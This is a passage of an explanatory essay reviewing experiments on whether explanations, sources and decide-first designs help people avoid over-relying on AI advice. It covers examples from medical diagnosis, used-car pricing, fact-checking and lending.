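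In 100 cases, clinicians would make about 73 correct diagnoses alone, 62 with the biased model's predictions, and 64 when they also saw its explanations. The gain of about two diagnoses from adding explanations was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may have helped a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the roughly 11 points lost to the biased predictions.

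One reason, based on Fok and Weld's argument, is that an explanation highlighting the lungs doesn't show a clinician whether the patient has pneumonia. If it highlights an irrelevant area, she has a reason to doubt the model, but only if she recognises this as a sign of bias rather than a badly drawn picture. These were written cases rather than real patients, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a hospital.

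### Trust and shared responsibility

An explanation might make wrong advice more persuasive. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) by asking 200 people whether each of twelve used cars cost more or less than 15,000 dollars. About half the people saw SHAP scores with the AI's advice. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its input data so that its advice was right only half the time. They measured how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which happened about once per person.

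People who found the AI more transparent also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with more of these harmful switches. The estimated link between transparency and harmful switches was 0.211 through competence and 0.217 through responsibility. The direct link was negative (−0.255), perhaps because understanding the advice helped some people to question it. The three links sum to 0.173, so people who saw the AI as more transparent made slightly more harmful switches overall.

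Matschak and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations can lead to over-reliance. But the experiment randomized only the explanations. After finishing the tasks, participants reported how transparent, competent and responsible the AI seemed, and someone who had just followed its advice several times might rate it more highly to justify doing so.

The effect of the explanations themselves was much less clear. Their correlation with harmful switches was 0.105, which implies about 1.1 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without. In a sample of this size, that difference could well be due to chance. Helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, hardly changed either. The study plausibly explains how an explanation could do harm, but it does not establish that these explanations did.

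### Making people decide first

One way to reduce over-reliance on advice is to make people think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people who chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. In one design, participants decided first and could revise their decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion with an explanation.

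The participants liked the most effective designs least. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a lender using this approach might help its most careful officers more than the others. Later studies did not always find such differences. Cau and Spano found none in accuracy when people saw explanations of loan advice, though their study did not make anyone decide first.

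Deciding before seeing an AI's suggestion doesn't reliably protect a correct judgment. In the dropout study, participants always chose first, yet they still abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 34% of the time when the AI disagreed. They kept a wrong answer 52% of the time when the AI had the right one. Those who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, which helps only if that choice was right. In the age-guessing study, people who guessed before seeing the network's estimate were off by an average of 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 for those who saw the estimate immediately.

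In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with advice. When people who had initially answered correctly received wrong advice, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases. AI-generated questions meant to make people reflect on the advice did not significantly improve accuracy. The study provides little evidence about which kind of prompt works best, because each design had only 18 participants and the paper mixes up some of the designs when reporting the results.

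An officer who decides before seeing the model's advice has to do the whole assessment herself, so the model saves her much less time. A lender might reserve this approach for cases where a wrong decision would be especially costly. It could also compare her first decisions with her final ones to learn whether the advice was improving her judgment.

### Sources and inconsistencies in a language model's answers

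A language model can cite sources for people to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people a model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies.

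Readers can easily spot an inconsistency in an explanation because they need no outside information. For example, an explanation might say that one river is 900 kilometres long and another 800, then conclude that the second is longer. But a wrong answer can also come with a consistent explanation, which gives the reader no such warning.

It is less clear why sources helped. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that participants in that experiment clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and that the researchers had chosen sources with correct information. Seeing sources may have made participants more careful, or participants may have judged the answer by the names of the websites. Neither would protect them when a cited page is real but doesn't support the answer. The same problem arises with OLMoTrace if nobody opens the documents it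 shows, because it chooses them for sharing words with the answer.

### Putting the evidence beside the explanation

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting two pieces of it in boxes on the same screen. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another also saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third saw no explanation. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

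All but three people opened some of the evidence, and 64% opened both pieces for every claim. The table shows how often each group used the AI's verdict.

| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Participants in this experiment were much better at telling right advice from wrong than those in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where participants followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. The comparison is only rough because the tasks were so different. In this experiment, people could also reject a verdict without working out the right answer.

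The explanations made no significant difference to these rates, so they didn't noticeably increase over-reliance either. But they made people less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people did so, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Some participants used the explanations as summaries, and others found errors by comparing them with the evidence. People who trusted the system less used the evidence more often.

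The experiment can't show that the evidence reduced over-reliance, because it had no comparison group without access to the evidence. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

Evidence can also make the advice unnecessary. In early trials, participants had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then set a five-minute limit and instead asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's verdict. An organisation that wants to save time may face the same problem, since staff who read all the evidence might reach the answer without a model.

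People who have evidence don't always judge it well. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess where it came from, and took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A false document full of precise figures might therefore have convinced them.

For the loan officer, the closest equivalent would be a display that shows bank statements beside the missed payments listed in the explanation, and whether the borrower repaid beside any similar past loan. She could then correct a clerical error or notice that the model had misjudged similar borrowers. She still couldn't verify that this applicant will default, and nobody has tested whether such a display would improve lending decisions.
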